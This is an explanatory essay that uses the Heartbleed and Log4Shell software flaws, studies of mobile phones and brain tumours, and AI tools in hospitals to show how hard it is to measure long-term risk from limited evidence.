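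OpenSSL had 11 developers, one of whom worked on it full-time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, the foundation behind it had received $2,000 in donations the year before and earned the rest of its income from consulting and support. OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code, and the donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, according to a calculation in ACM Queue.

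### Log4Shell

Log4j records what a program does, which helps developers trace errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. In July 2013 a member of the public submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data on other computers while it wrote a record, and the team reviewed and accepted it. The feature did not properly check these requests, so an outsider who could get text into the records could make a server running Log4j run code of their choosing.

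The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, traces the disclosure and exploitation of the Log4j flaw. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Word of it spread on social media on 9 December, a day before Apache released a fix. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Five days after the public disclosure, one internet company was recording 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

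| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Library | OpenSSL (encryption) | Log4j (record-keeping) |
| Flaw entered the code | 31 December 2011 | 18 July 2013 |
| Fix released | 7 April 2014 | 10 December 2021 |
| Systems affected | 24–55% of popular encrypted websites | over 17,000 Java packages; perhaps hundreds of millions of devices |
| Maintainers | 11 developers, one full-time | volunteers |
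| Still without a fix | 3% of popular encrypted websites after two months | 75% of affected packages after ten days |

As is normal for open-source projects, Apache had no list of Log4j's users, so every organisation had to search its own systems for the software. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, or about 18 years of one person's work. Researchers reported four more flaws in Log4j by the end of December, and teams that had updated promptly had to update again.

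Repairs were also slow because Log4j was often several levels down in a chain of packages. Java developers usually name an exact version of each library they use. After Apache fixed Log4j, the maintainers of a package that used it had to switch to the fixed version and publish an update before the maintainers of the next package up could do the same. If Log4j is five levels down and each maintainer takes two weeks, the fix reaches the top after ten weeks. If each has a 90% chance of ever updating, the chance that all five do is 59%. A developer at the top can avoid the wait by naming the fixed version directly, but only if they know that Log4j is there. Google found that fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever received a fix.

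Packages written in the programming language JavaScript often accept any newer version of a library, so both fixes and new faults in the library spread as soon as developers rebuild their programs.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But many organisations kept no records of such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary, so there may have been more than the board knew of. Some criminals did use the flaw to install ransomware. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

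### What years of use can prove

Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times in the three months before the disclosure. Even this popularity had not brought its serious fault to light sooner.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a program fails at random at some constant but unknown rate λ, and has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability of that clean record is e^(−λt₀), so low rates are now more believable than high ones. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, averaging over all of them gives

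chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Code that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. After a year without a failure, the chance of ten more such years is 1 in 11.

Critical aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By this formula, a system must run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have even a 50% chance of running another billion without failure. The rule of three, which sets a stricter standard of proof, requires three billion hours.

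Other evidence can help, but less than one might hope. Suppose a team has built n products and all of them met the required standard. With no other information, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. In their follow-up article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the doubt is then about whether the simulation is right. They stood by their basic message but objected to readers who had turned it into a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

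Wide use is good at exposing accidental failures in software, because a million computers running day and night add up to a billion hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. On a million machines, each of those faults would cause an error about 200 times a year.

But the formula applies only if future inputs resemble past ones. An ordinary program has no reason to misstate the length of a heartbeat message, so billions of normal connections to OpenSSL gave almost no evidence about what would happen if one did. An attacker who knows of a flaw can send the triggering input every time. In traffic records from four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of Heartbleed attacks before the disclosure, then attempts from almost 700 sources, starting within a day of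 it. The failure rate was close to zero for two years and then jumped, which a calculation based on a constant rate could not have predicted. Latency here is the time until somebody finds the flaw, and it depends on how many skilled people are looking.

### Whether anyone reads open code

The usual defence of open-source code is that anyone can look for faults and fix them. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

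Both cases partly support this. People outside the projects found and reported both flaws. Because it had the source code, Google was able to repair its own servers on the day Mehta found Heartbleed, 11 days before it told OpenSSL. During Log4Shell, companies whose suppliers had no update ready could remove the faulty part themselves. Users of closed software usually have to wait for the supplier.

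Anyone can read open-source code, but few qualified people may actually do so. Heartbleed went unreported for two years while large companies and governments relied on OpenSSL. Researchers gave public talks in 2015 and 2016 about the dangers of the kind of lookup that Log4j performed, but nobody reported the flaw in Log4j until 2021. Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated tests would not have caught it. The board concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j when the flaw was introduced in 2013 had no such help.

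Working in public can also reveal a flaw before a repair is available. Apache's developers discussed their repair on a public website from 29 November 2021, 11 days before they released it, so anyone watching could have worked out the flaw. The earliest known use of the flaw was on 1 December, though the company that saw it thought someone was probably testing the Alibaba engineer's original demonstration.

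Heartbleed and Log4Shell show that users cannot treat openness as evidence that someone has checked the code. They do not show that closed software is safer. Outsiders cannot easily search closed code, so it may contain many old flaws that nobody has reported.

### Money, ingredient lists and the law

Heartbleed brought OpenSSL funding it had lacked. In April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, created a fund backed by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the first grants would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit of the code, and support two other projects. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, had asked for at least six full-time developers. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* adds that the fund made possible the team's first meeting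 in 15 years. According to eWeek, companies had committed about $5.5 million over three years.

Log4j was not among the first three projects. Its flaw was already ten months old, but nobody choosing the projects could have known about it. A fund that pays for a few projects has to guess where the next serious flaw is. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board still described open-source developers as thinly resourced volunteers. In February of that year, the Open Source Security Foundation began a program to help maintainers search for unknown flaws in 10,000 popular projects, with an initial $5 million from two technology companies, or $500 per project. One US department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, which would have cost $3.3 million at $100 an hour, the rate assumed for a good programmer in ACM Queue.

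A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a program. In theory, an owner could have searched such lists for Log4j in minutes. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used these lists, and none reported having found Log4j that way. Some lists left out version numbers, and suppliers filled in the fields differently, so computers could not search them reliably. Even a perfect list would only have shortened the search, and maintainers would still have had to update each package.

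The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires such lists for most hardware and software products with a digital connection sold in the EU. Manufacturers must also fix security flaws throughout a product's support period and tell the maintainers of a component about any flaw they find in it. Under the act as adopted, they must report flaws that attackers are already using from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Volunteers who do not sell their code are largely exempt, so the responsibility falls on the companies that profit from it, though the act does not make those companies pay the volunteers.

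The act requires manufacturers to list at least a product's top-level components, the ones they chose directly. In Google's first count, more than 80% of the affected packages included Log4j indirectly, through other components. A manufacturer could therefore meet the minimum and still be unable to tell whether a product contains a component with a similar flaw.

### Old flaws that AI finds

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. OpenAI says that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said that the underlying bug was a decade old and that AI had made it much easier to turn into a working attack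 (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and mass activity to shortly after the release. Many organisations took their websites offline. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that this was a precaution and does not show that they had been hacked. On 22 October, Popular AI still described the incident as an ongoing security problem.

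Hidden dependence again complicated the repair. Many websites use WordPress, a publishing system written in PHP, and Cross reports that updating WordPress did not fix the PHP underneath it. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Fortinet and other firms had to check whether their own products were affected. Within a week, researchers had reported another serious PHP flaw, this time without an emergency fix, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

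AI audits can supply evidence that ordinary use does not, because they can search for the unusual inputs an attacker would choose. They could also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one audit finds 20 serious flaws in a library and a second, independent audit finds 15, including 10 of the same ones. The second audit caught half of the flaws the first found, so it probably catches about half of all flaws, which would make the total about 30. Together the audits found 25, so about five would remain.

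Audits by similar AI models are unlikely to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If two AI models miss the same difficult flaws, their results will overlap heavily and the code will look cleaner than it is.

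Attackers can use the same AI tools, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. Maintainers have to check each report and write a fix, and then every machine owner has to install it. AI can speed up the first two steps, but installation still depends on owners who may not know what software they are running. Some unrepaired machines used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill to attack them, and AI is removing that protection.

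AI audits will probably make well-maintained software safer, as developers fix old flaws and users receive the updates automatically. Machines that nobody updates will not benefit, and each newly published flaw makes them easier to attack. Arghire reports that many servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

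## Mobile phones, where later evidence was reassuring

Handheld mobile phones came into use in the 1980s, and the main worry was that their radio waves might cause brain tumours. By 2011 the world had about five billion mobile subscriptions, but few people had used a phone for more than 15 years, so nobody could yet know whether decades of use would cause cancer. That year an agency of the World Health Organization classified the radiation as possibly carcinogenic. Researchers have since followed hundreds of thousands of users and found no increase in brain tumours, although they have followed few people for as long as 30 years. These studies did not examine whether smartphones harm attention or mood.

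### How a phone exposes the head

A phone sends its signal to the nearest mast as radio waves, and the user's body absorbs some of their energy. X-rays can cause cancer because they carry enough energy to break chemical bonds in DNA. At 1 GHz, a typical phone frequency, each photon (the smallest packet of radiation) has roughly a millionth of the energy needed to do that. The waves do warm tissue, but safety limits keep this heating within the range of the body's normal temperature changes.

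*Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* (Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the laboratory research and found no established mechanism by which radio waves could cause cancer, and no finding of cancer in animals that other teams had reproduced. This made a risk less likely but did not rule out an undiscovered mechanism. Only studies of people could show whether phone users were getting more tumours.

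A mobile phone's radio waves weaken quickly with distance, so a phone held to the ear exposes the head far more than the rest of the body. On that side of the brain, the temporal lobe, which lies beside the ear, absorbs 50 to 60% of the energy. Researchers have therefore concentrated on three tumours: glioma, a brain cancer; meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain; and acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain.

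### The Interphone study

When a disease is rare, starting with the patients is quicker. In a *case-control study*, researchers ask patients and similar people without the disease (the controls) about their past, then compare the answers. The largest study of this kind on mobile phones was Interphone, which covered 13 countries and cost about €19 million.

*Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (INTERPHONE Study Group, 2010) compared 2,708 people with glioma and 2,409 with meningioma, diagnosed between 2000 and 2004 at ages 30 to 59, with controls matched by age, sex and region. Anyone who had made at least one call a week for six months counted as a regular user. Half of the regular users among the glioma controls had spent less than about 100 hours on calls in their lives.

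Regular users had a 19% lower risk of glioma and a 21% lower risk of meningioma than people who were not regular users. It is biologically implausible that phones protected them from brain tumours. Among the tenth of users who reported the most call time, at least 1,640 hours, the risk of glioma was 40% higher than among people who were not regular users (95% confidence interval 3% to 89%). But in the next-heaviest tenth, it was 29% lower. The risk did not rise with the number of calls, and people who had started ten or more years earlier had about the same risk as those who were not regular users.

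The apparent protection was partly due to who agreed to take part. About 30% of the healthy people invited as controls refused, compared with 11% of the patients, and people who refused tended to use phones less. The controls therefore included too many phone users. Swerdlow and colleagues report that this alone would make phones seem to reduce the risk by 8 to 13%. Headaches and other early symptoms may also have discouraged some people with undiagnosed tumours from buying a phone.

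### Recall bias

The increase among the heaviest users could come from *recall bias*, which arises when people with a disease remember or report their past differently from people without it. Patients often search for a cause of their illness, and a brain tumour can damage memory.

A few people who exaggerate their phone use can have a large effect on a study's results. Suppose phones don't affect risk, and 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls each include 50 true heavy users. If 3% of the other patients overstate their use enough to count as heavy users, but only 1% of the other controls do, researchers will count about 79 heavy users among the patients and 60 among the controls. Heavy use will then appear to raise the risk by about a third.

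Interphone's data contain signs of such errors. Ten patients but no controls reported spending more than 12 hours a day on calls. The highest risks were among people who had started using a phone only one to four years earlier but reported at least 1,640 hours of calls in total, which is more than an hour a day. Their risk of meningioma was almost five times that of non-users, although meningiomas usually take much longer to develop.

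In *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk* (2024), Bouaoun, Byrnes and colleagues tested whether errors like these could explain the whole pattern. They simulated 5,000 studies in which phones had no effect on glioma, and added reporting errors of the size earlier researchers had found by comparing people's answers with phone company records. The simulated studies also showed a reduced risk among light users and, on average, a 91% higher risk among the heaviest. Reporting errors are therefore enough to produce Interphone's result, though the simulation cannot prove that they did.

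Some of Interphone's results are consistent with phones causing tumours. The heaviest users had an 87% higher risk of glioma in the temporal lobe, and patients' tumours tended to be on the side where they said they held the phone. Patients who blame the phone may misremember the side, but doctors recorded the lobe, so the temporal lobe result is harder to dismiss, although it is imprecise. But when researchers at many of the study centres mapped the exact position of each glioma, they found no link with distance from the phone.

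### "Possibly carcinogenic"

In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, brought together 31 scientists from 14 countries to assess the evidence. They classified radio-frequency fields as Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2011) called the human evidence "limited", meaning that a causal link was credible but the group could not confidently rule out chance, bias or other differences between the people compared.

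IARC's groups, including Group 2B, rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not the size of the risk. Even so, IARC's director, Christopher Wild, recommended hands-free sets and texting until better evidence was available. Two years later, the European Environment Agency listed mobile phones among its early warnings of possible harm.

Animal experiments gave another reason for caution. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported more heart tumours in male rats after long exposure to phone radiation. The rats' whole bodies were exposed to higher levels than phone users receive, and the exposed males lived longer on average than the unexposed ones, which makes the result hard to apply to people. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection* (2025) describes how the FDA and the bodies that set exposure limits dismissed the findings. Critics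 cite them alongside similar experiments by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy and argue that IARC should now classify the radiation as a probable or even a known cause of cancer. IARC's advisers asked for a new evaluation in 2019 and again in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the agency had not set a date.

### Following users forward

A *cohort study* avoids recall bias by recording what people do while they are healthy and then waiting to see who falls ill. *Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours* (2011) used existing Danish records to link 358,403 people who had taken out a mobile phone subscription before 1995 to the national cancer register. It found no increase in brain tumours, even after more than ten years. But the records did not show how much anyone talked, and they left out company subscriptions, which many of the heaviest early users probably had. Anyone who bought a phone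 in 1996 or later counted as a non-subscriber. All these errors would tend to hide a real effect.

British researchers asked 776,156 women born between 1935 and 1950 about their phone use. Those who used phones had 0.97 times the risk of brain tumours of those who never did, according to *The UK Million women study shows no risk of brain tumours*, a summary by ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency. This study could not assess the risk to the heaviest users either.

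COSMOS was designed to fill that gap. Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, followed 264,574 adults in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, who joined between 2007 and 2012. Participants described their past phone use in a questionnaire, and phone companies supplied three months of call records for some of them. The researchers corrected everyone's answers by replacing each category of reported use with its average in the call records, and they subtracted hands-free calls. Over a median of seven years, doctors diagnosed 149 gliomas, 89 meningiomas and 29 acoustic neuromas.

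| Study | Group | Tumour | Risk compared with non-users or light users (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPHONE Study Group | 10 or more years since first use | Glioma | 0.98 (0.76–1.26) |
| INTERPHONE Study Group | Heaviest tenth of users, by their own account | Glioma | 1.40 (1.03–1.89) |
| Million Women Study | Any use | All brain tumours | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) |
| Feychting and colleagues | 15 or more years of use before joining | Glioma | 0.97 (0.62–1.52) |
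| Feychting and colleagues | Heaviest tenth, by corrected call time | Glioma | 1.07 (0.62–1.86) |
| COSMOS, Danish and British cohorts combined | 10 or more years since first use | Glioma | 0.94 (0.84–1.04) |

The heaviest users in Interphone reported more than four times as much call time as their phone companies recorded, so 1,640 reported hours probably meant about 400 actual hours. Half the participants in COSMOS had more than 464 corrected hours, and a quarter had at least 1,062. If 400 hours raised the risk of glioma by 40%, COSMOS should have shown signs of it, but people with 464 to 1,061 hours had 0.99 times the risk of lighter users, and those with more had 0.92 times. The upper limit of uncertainty for the heaviest users was 1.44, so COSMOS alone cannot quite exclude a 40% increase.

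*COSMOS*, a 2024 letter to the journal by Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues, called the study methodologically flawed, and the study's researchers published a reply. Phone companies had also paid for some of the work, much as the lead industry had funded Kehoe. But most of the money came from public bodies, the companies' contracts gave them no control over the results, and the tumour counts came from national cancer registers. Industry influence is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

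### National tumour rates

If phones caused many brain tumours, national cancer statistics would eventually show a rise, and those statistics don't depend on people's memory of their phone use. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* (2025) examined American rates from 2000 to 2021, by which time the country had more phone subscriptions than people. Rates of most brain tumours were stable, including those in the temporal lobe. Meningiomas rose slightly, probably because more brain scans found tumours that caused no symptoms. Researchers in Australia and the Nordic countries have also found no rise that matches the spread of phones.

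These statistics are strong evidence against a large risk. Swedish case-control studies led by Lennart Hardell had reported much higher risks than Interphone did, in some cases after only a few hours of calls and soon after people started using a phone. With nearly everyone using phones, such risks would have pushed national rates up sharply. A small risk could still go undetected. If only the heaviest tenth of users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, the national rate would rise by 4%, a change that improvements in diagnosis could easily cause or conceal. Based on the number of cases in 2008, that would still be about 6,000 extra gliomas a year worldwide.

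### The WHO reviews and their critics

The WHO commissioned 12 systematic reviews of the health effects of radio waves. The one on cancer in people, published in 2024, covered 63 papers from 1994 to 2022. It found no link between mobile phones and glioma, meningioma, acoustic neuroma, or tumours of the pituitary or salivary glands. The risk of the three most studied tumours did not rise with years of use, call time or number of calls.

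The sharpest criticism concerns the reviews of laboratory research. Lin (2025), in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, argues that some of the reviewers had already decided that heating was the only danger. He calculates that one review, on oxidative stress (a kind of chemical damage to cells), left out about 99.5% of the relevant research. He cites researcher Henry Lai's list of 367 papers on such effects, 89% of which reported a significant result.

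That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because small experiments are easier to publish when they find an effect. Kenneth Foster, an emeritus professor of bioengineering, says in a September 2026 Scientific American article (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*) that many studies in this field have been small, exploratory and prone to bias. A 2026 reply to Lin, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure*, points out that the WHO reviewers judged most of the studies too poor to support firm conclusions but did not dismiss effects other than heating. If the reviewers are right, the laboratory research can neither establish a danger nor offer much reassurance, and the case that phones are safe rests mainly on the studies of people.

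Scientists still disagree about whether radiofrequency radiation harms health. *Epidemiological criteria for causation applied to human health harms from RF-EMF exposure* (Frank, 2025) notes that published reviews have reached very different conclusions. In 2026 Australia's radiation agency stood by its view that exposure within the limits poses no risk to health. The US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the public in September for information about harm from wireless devices, including personal stories. Like Interphone's interviews, such stories rely on people's memories, and they also lack a comparison group.

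### What remains open

Radiation-induced brain tumours can take decades to appear. The average delay was about 28 years in people who had X-ray treatment for ringworm of the scalp, and 38 years among atomic bomb survivors. IARC's *Possible relationship between use of mobile phones and the risk of cancer* (2011) acknowledged that no study could detect a risk that emerged only after 15 to 20 years. COSMOS has since covered somewhat longer use. Nearly a third of its participants had used a phone for at least 15 years when they joined, so many had used one for about 22 years by the end of the follow-up. Every study so far could still have missed a risk that takes 30 years or more to emerge.

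Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, argue that researchers have been looking for the wrong effect. Since brain tumours grow unnoticed for decades, most patients in these studies already had one when they got a phone. Perhaps phones do not start tumours but make existing ones grow faster, so that doctors find them earlier. The relative risk would then be

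relative risk = e^(βs)

where β is the rate at which glioma becomes more common with each year of age, about 0.03 to 0.05 in adults, and s is the number of years by which the phone brings the diagnosis forward. Kundi and Hutter pooled four sets of case-control results for long-term users, which gave a risk 22% above normal. They calculate that phones would produce this if they brought diagnosis forward by 32% of the time a person had used one. For ten years of use, s is 3.2 years and the risk rises by only 10 to 17%, which few studies could detect.

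The idea is consistent with a surprising result from MOBI-Kids, the largest case-control study of brain tumours in children and young adults, which mostly found slightly lower risks among phone users. Many of these tumours become rarer with age in childhood, so β is negative and faster growth would make the relative risk fall below 1. But a theory that can explain a higher risk, a lower risk and no difference is hard to disprove. The theory also assumes that the 22% is real, although that figure comes from case-control studies, where recall bias is hardest to exclude.

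National glioma rates offer a rough test of Kundi and Hutter's idea. If they are right, 20 years of phone use would bring diagnosis forward by 6.4 years, and glioma rates at each adult age would be 21 to 38% higher if everyone used phones that long. By 2021 a large share of American adults had used phones for nearly 20 years, yet rates had stayed stable. This is evidence against an effect as large as 32%, though a smaller one could have gone undetected.

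Exposure from childhood is the other large gap. The cohorts included only adults, and few people who had a phone at the age of ten have yet reached the ages at which glioma is most common. EHN's *European Union study finds children absorb more wireless radiation than adults* (2026) reports on 550 computer simulations in which children's bodies absorbed more energy than adults' at frequencies below 6 GHz. A higher dose matters only if the dose does harm, but the finding is a good reason to follow people who used phones as children into middle age. The dose from each call has fallen, however, because third-generation (3G) phones, which arrived in the early 2000s, exposed the brain to far less radiation than the second-generation phones that most COSMOS participants had used for years.

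### What a stricter rule would have cost

If regulators in the 1990s had refused to allow mobile phones until someone had shown that they did not cause brain cancer, most people would in practice have had to wait until about the 2020s to use one. In the COSMOS study, about 8 people in 100,000 developed a glioma each year. At that rate, researchers would have needed about 2.9 million person-years of observation to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% increase, for example 290,000 people followed for ten years, half of them with phones. To allow for a slow-growing tumour, they would have had to wait another 15 or 20 years before starting to count cases.

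On the evidence so far, a ban would have prevented few brain tumours, if any. For 25 years or more, people would have been without mobile phones for everyday convenience and for calling for help from roadsides and remote places. Many people in poorer countries had no other telephone. Regulators in the 1990s could have known how long it would take to measure the risk, but not how small it would turn out to be.

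Regulators had cheaper precautions available. Headsets remove nearly all the exposure to the head, and regulators could have required makers to supply one with every phone. They could also have tightened the exposure limits for later models, since people replace their phones every few years. This made phones easier to correct than leaded petrol, whose residue stays in the soil. If the radiation had proved harmful, regulators could have reduced it without shutting down the networks, although tumours already growing would still have appeared for years.

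A rule that produced evidence sooner would have been the most useful. Phone companies already kept call records for billing, but COSMOS did not begin recruiting until 2007. An earlier American cohort study stopped a year after recruiting its members. Interphone cost €19 million, less than half a cent for each of the world's 4.6 billion mobile subscriptions. A charge of one cent per subscription would have paid for two such studies, or for a large cohort study starting in the 1990s, which would by now have followed its first members for almost 30 years.

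## Artificial intelligence in hospitals and everyday use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from examples, so programmers do not have to write out every rule. Hospitals use it to read scans and to predict which patients will get worse. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people now use for writing, study, advice and companionship. It runs on a *large language model*, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers.

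Nobody yet knows the effects of decades of AI use, because few people have used a chatbot for even three years. Hospitals have used simpler AI tools for longer, and some of these spread widely before anyone outside the companies that made them had tested them properly.

### How long people have used chatbots

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Even if everyone who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2023 still did, about 92% of the 2026 users would have used it for less than three years, which limits the time in which a slow harm could have appeared.

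The 8% is approximate. OpenAI counts the people who use its products in a given week, so the 2023 figure leaves out anyone who had tried ChatGPT but did not open it that week. Some people who used ChatGPT in 2023 have since stopped, which lowers the true share. The 2026 figure also covers all of OpenAI's products. Neither figure measures how much people use the products, so someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who consults a chatbot for hours a day.

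The number of users rose eightfold in the first two years and by about half in the third. Because growth has slowed, the share of long-term users should now start to rise, by the growth formula for late harms. But a harm that takes five years to develop would become visible only after more than a billion people had started using the technology.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment has to start quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites work linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in deaths. Epic Systems, whose software holds patients' records for many American hospitals, added an alarm that calculates a sepsis risk score from the record. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated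 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis alarm, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The researchers measured the alarm's *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect alarm 1. The alarm scored 0.63, while its fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

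Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model's alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It went off in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one warning in eight was right.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figure may come from the data Epic used to build the alarm. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that one of the alarm's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A score that jumps after the prescription looks accurate in old records, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. The Michigan team therefore excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in.

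Epic disputed the result, but it had identified sepsis differently, from hospital billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers told the university's news service that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Other outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so the same alarm could evidently be fairly good in one hospital and useless in another.

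Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version used a fixed formula, while the second is trained on each hospital's own records and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address much of the criticism of the original.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it calculates risk | fixed formula | trained on each hospital's own records |
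| AUC in outside tests | 0.47–0.83 | 0.82–0.92 in four health systems |
| Remaining problems | missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan | many alarms, few of them right; results vary by hospital |

The four-system test of version 2 covered 227,091 hospital stays and appeared in February 2026, more than three years after the release. The AUCs were high, but most alarms could still be false because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 80% of them and 15% of the others. It would be right for 56 patients and wrong for about 140, so fewer than a third of the warnings would be correct. The researchers advised hospitals to test the alarm on their own patients and find ways to silence needless warnings.

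Both tests measured how well the scores sort patients by risk, but neither could show whether more patients survive in hospitals that use the alarm. The AUC is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like the extra heartbeats that flecainide suppressed. It is probably a better one, because patients are more likely to survive sepsis when staff find it early. But that benefit depends on how nurses respond after many alarms in a shift, which an AUC cannot measure.

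### Approval, and checks after installation

By 5 December 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for evidence on these devices. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or return to hospital.

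Many of these devices reach the market because the maker shows that they resemble a device already on sale. This is a less demanding test than the one the 1962 law set for new drugs. Lunde gives this route as one reason firms do not run larger trials, along with the difficulty of organising trials across several hospitals and the lack of financial reward.

A count of three somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a program that measures a bone on an X-ray may not need a trial that counts deaths, and a search of registers can miss a trial that does not name the device. Even so, Lunde found a registered prospective trial of any kind for only 1 device in 40.

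AI scribes, a newer kind of hospital tool built on language models, listen to consultations and write the notes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for searching patient records, describes two studies of scribes. One followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations and measured their burnout and the time they spent on notes, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. The other, a randomised trial with 238 doctors, also focused on efficiency. It recorded occasional mistakes but had no systematic way to describe or correct them.

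Because testing before approval is limited, much depends on what hospitals check afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for evidence on clinical AI after development. Of 1,214 records, 18 studies qualified, and only a few of those monitored a tool in live use. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and radiology was the main field.

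The 18 studies show why checking is difficult. In one, researchers ran a model in a *silent trial*, in which it makes predictions about real patients but doctors do not see the predictions. The model had done well on old records but did markedly worse in the trial. In another, the scores still ranked patients in about the right order, but the risk estimates had become inaccurate, so an average measure of accuracy would have given little warning. A third team linked changes in the number of false alarms to the make of the scanner.

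A successful tool can also appear to fail. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat them all and prevent deterioration in 30. The hospital's records will show that only 10 of the 100 deteriorated, so the model will seem wrong about the other 90. If engineers then retrain it on those records, it will learn to rate similar patients as low risk. El Arab and colleagues include a study that demonstrates this effect and a method of monitoring that avoids it.

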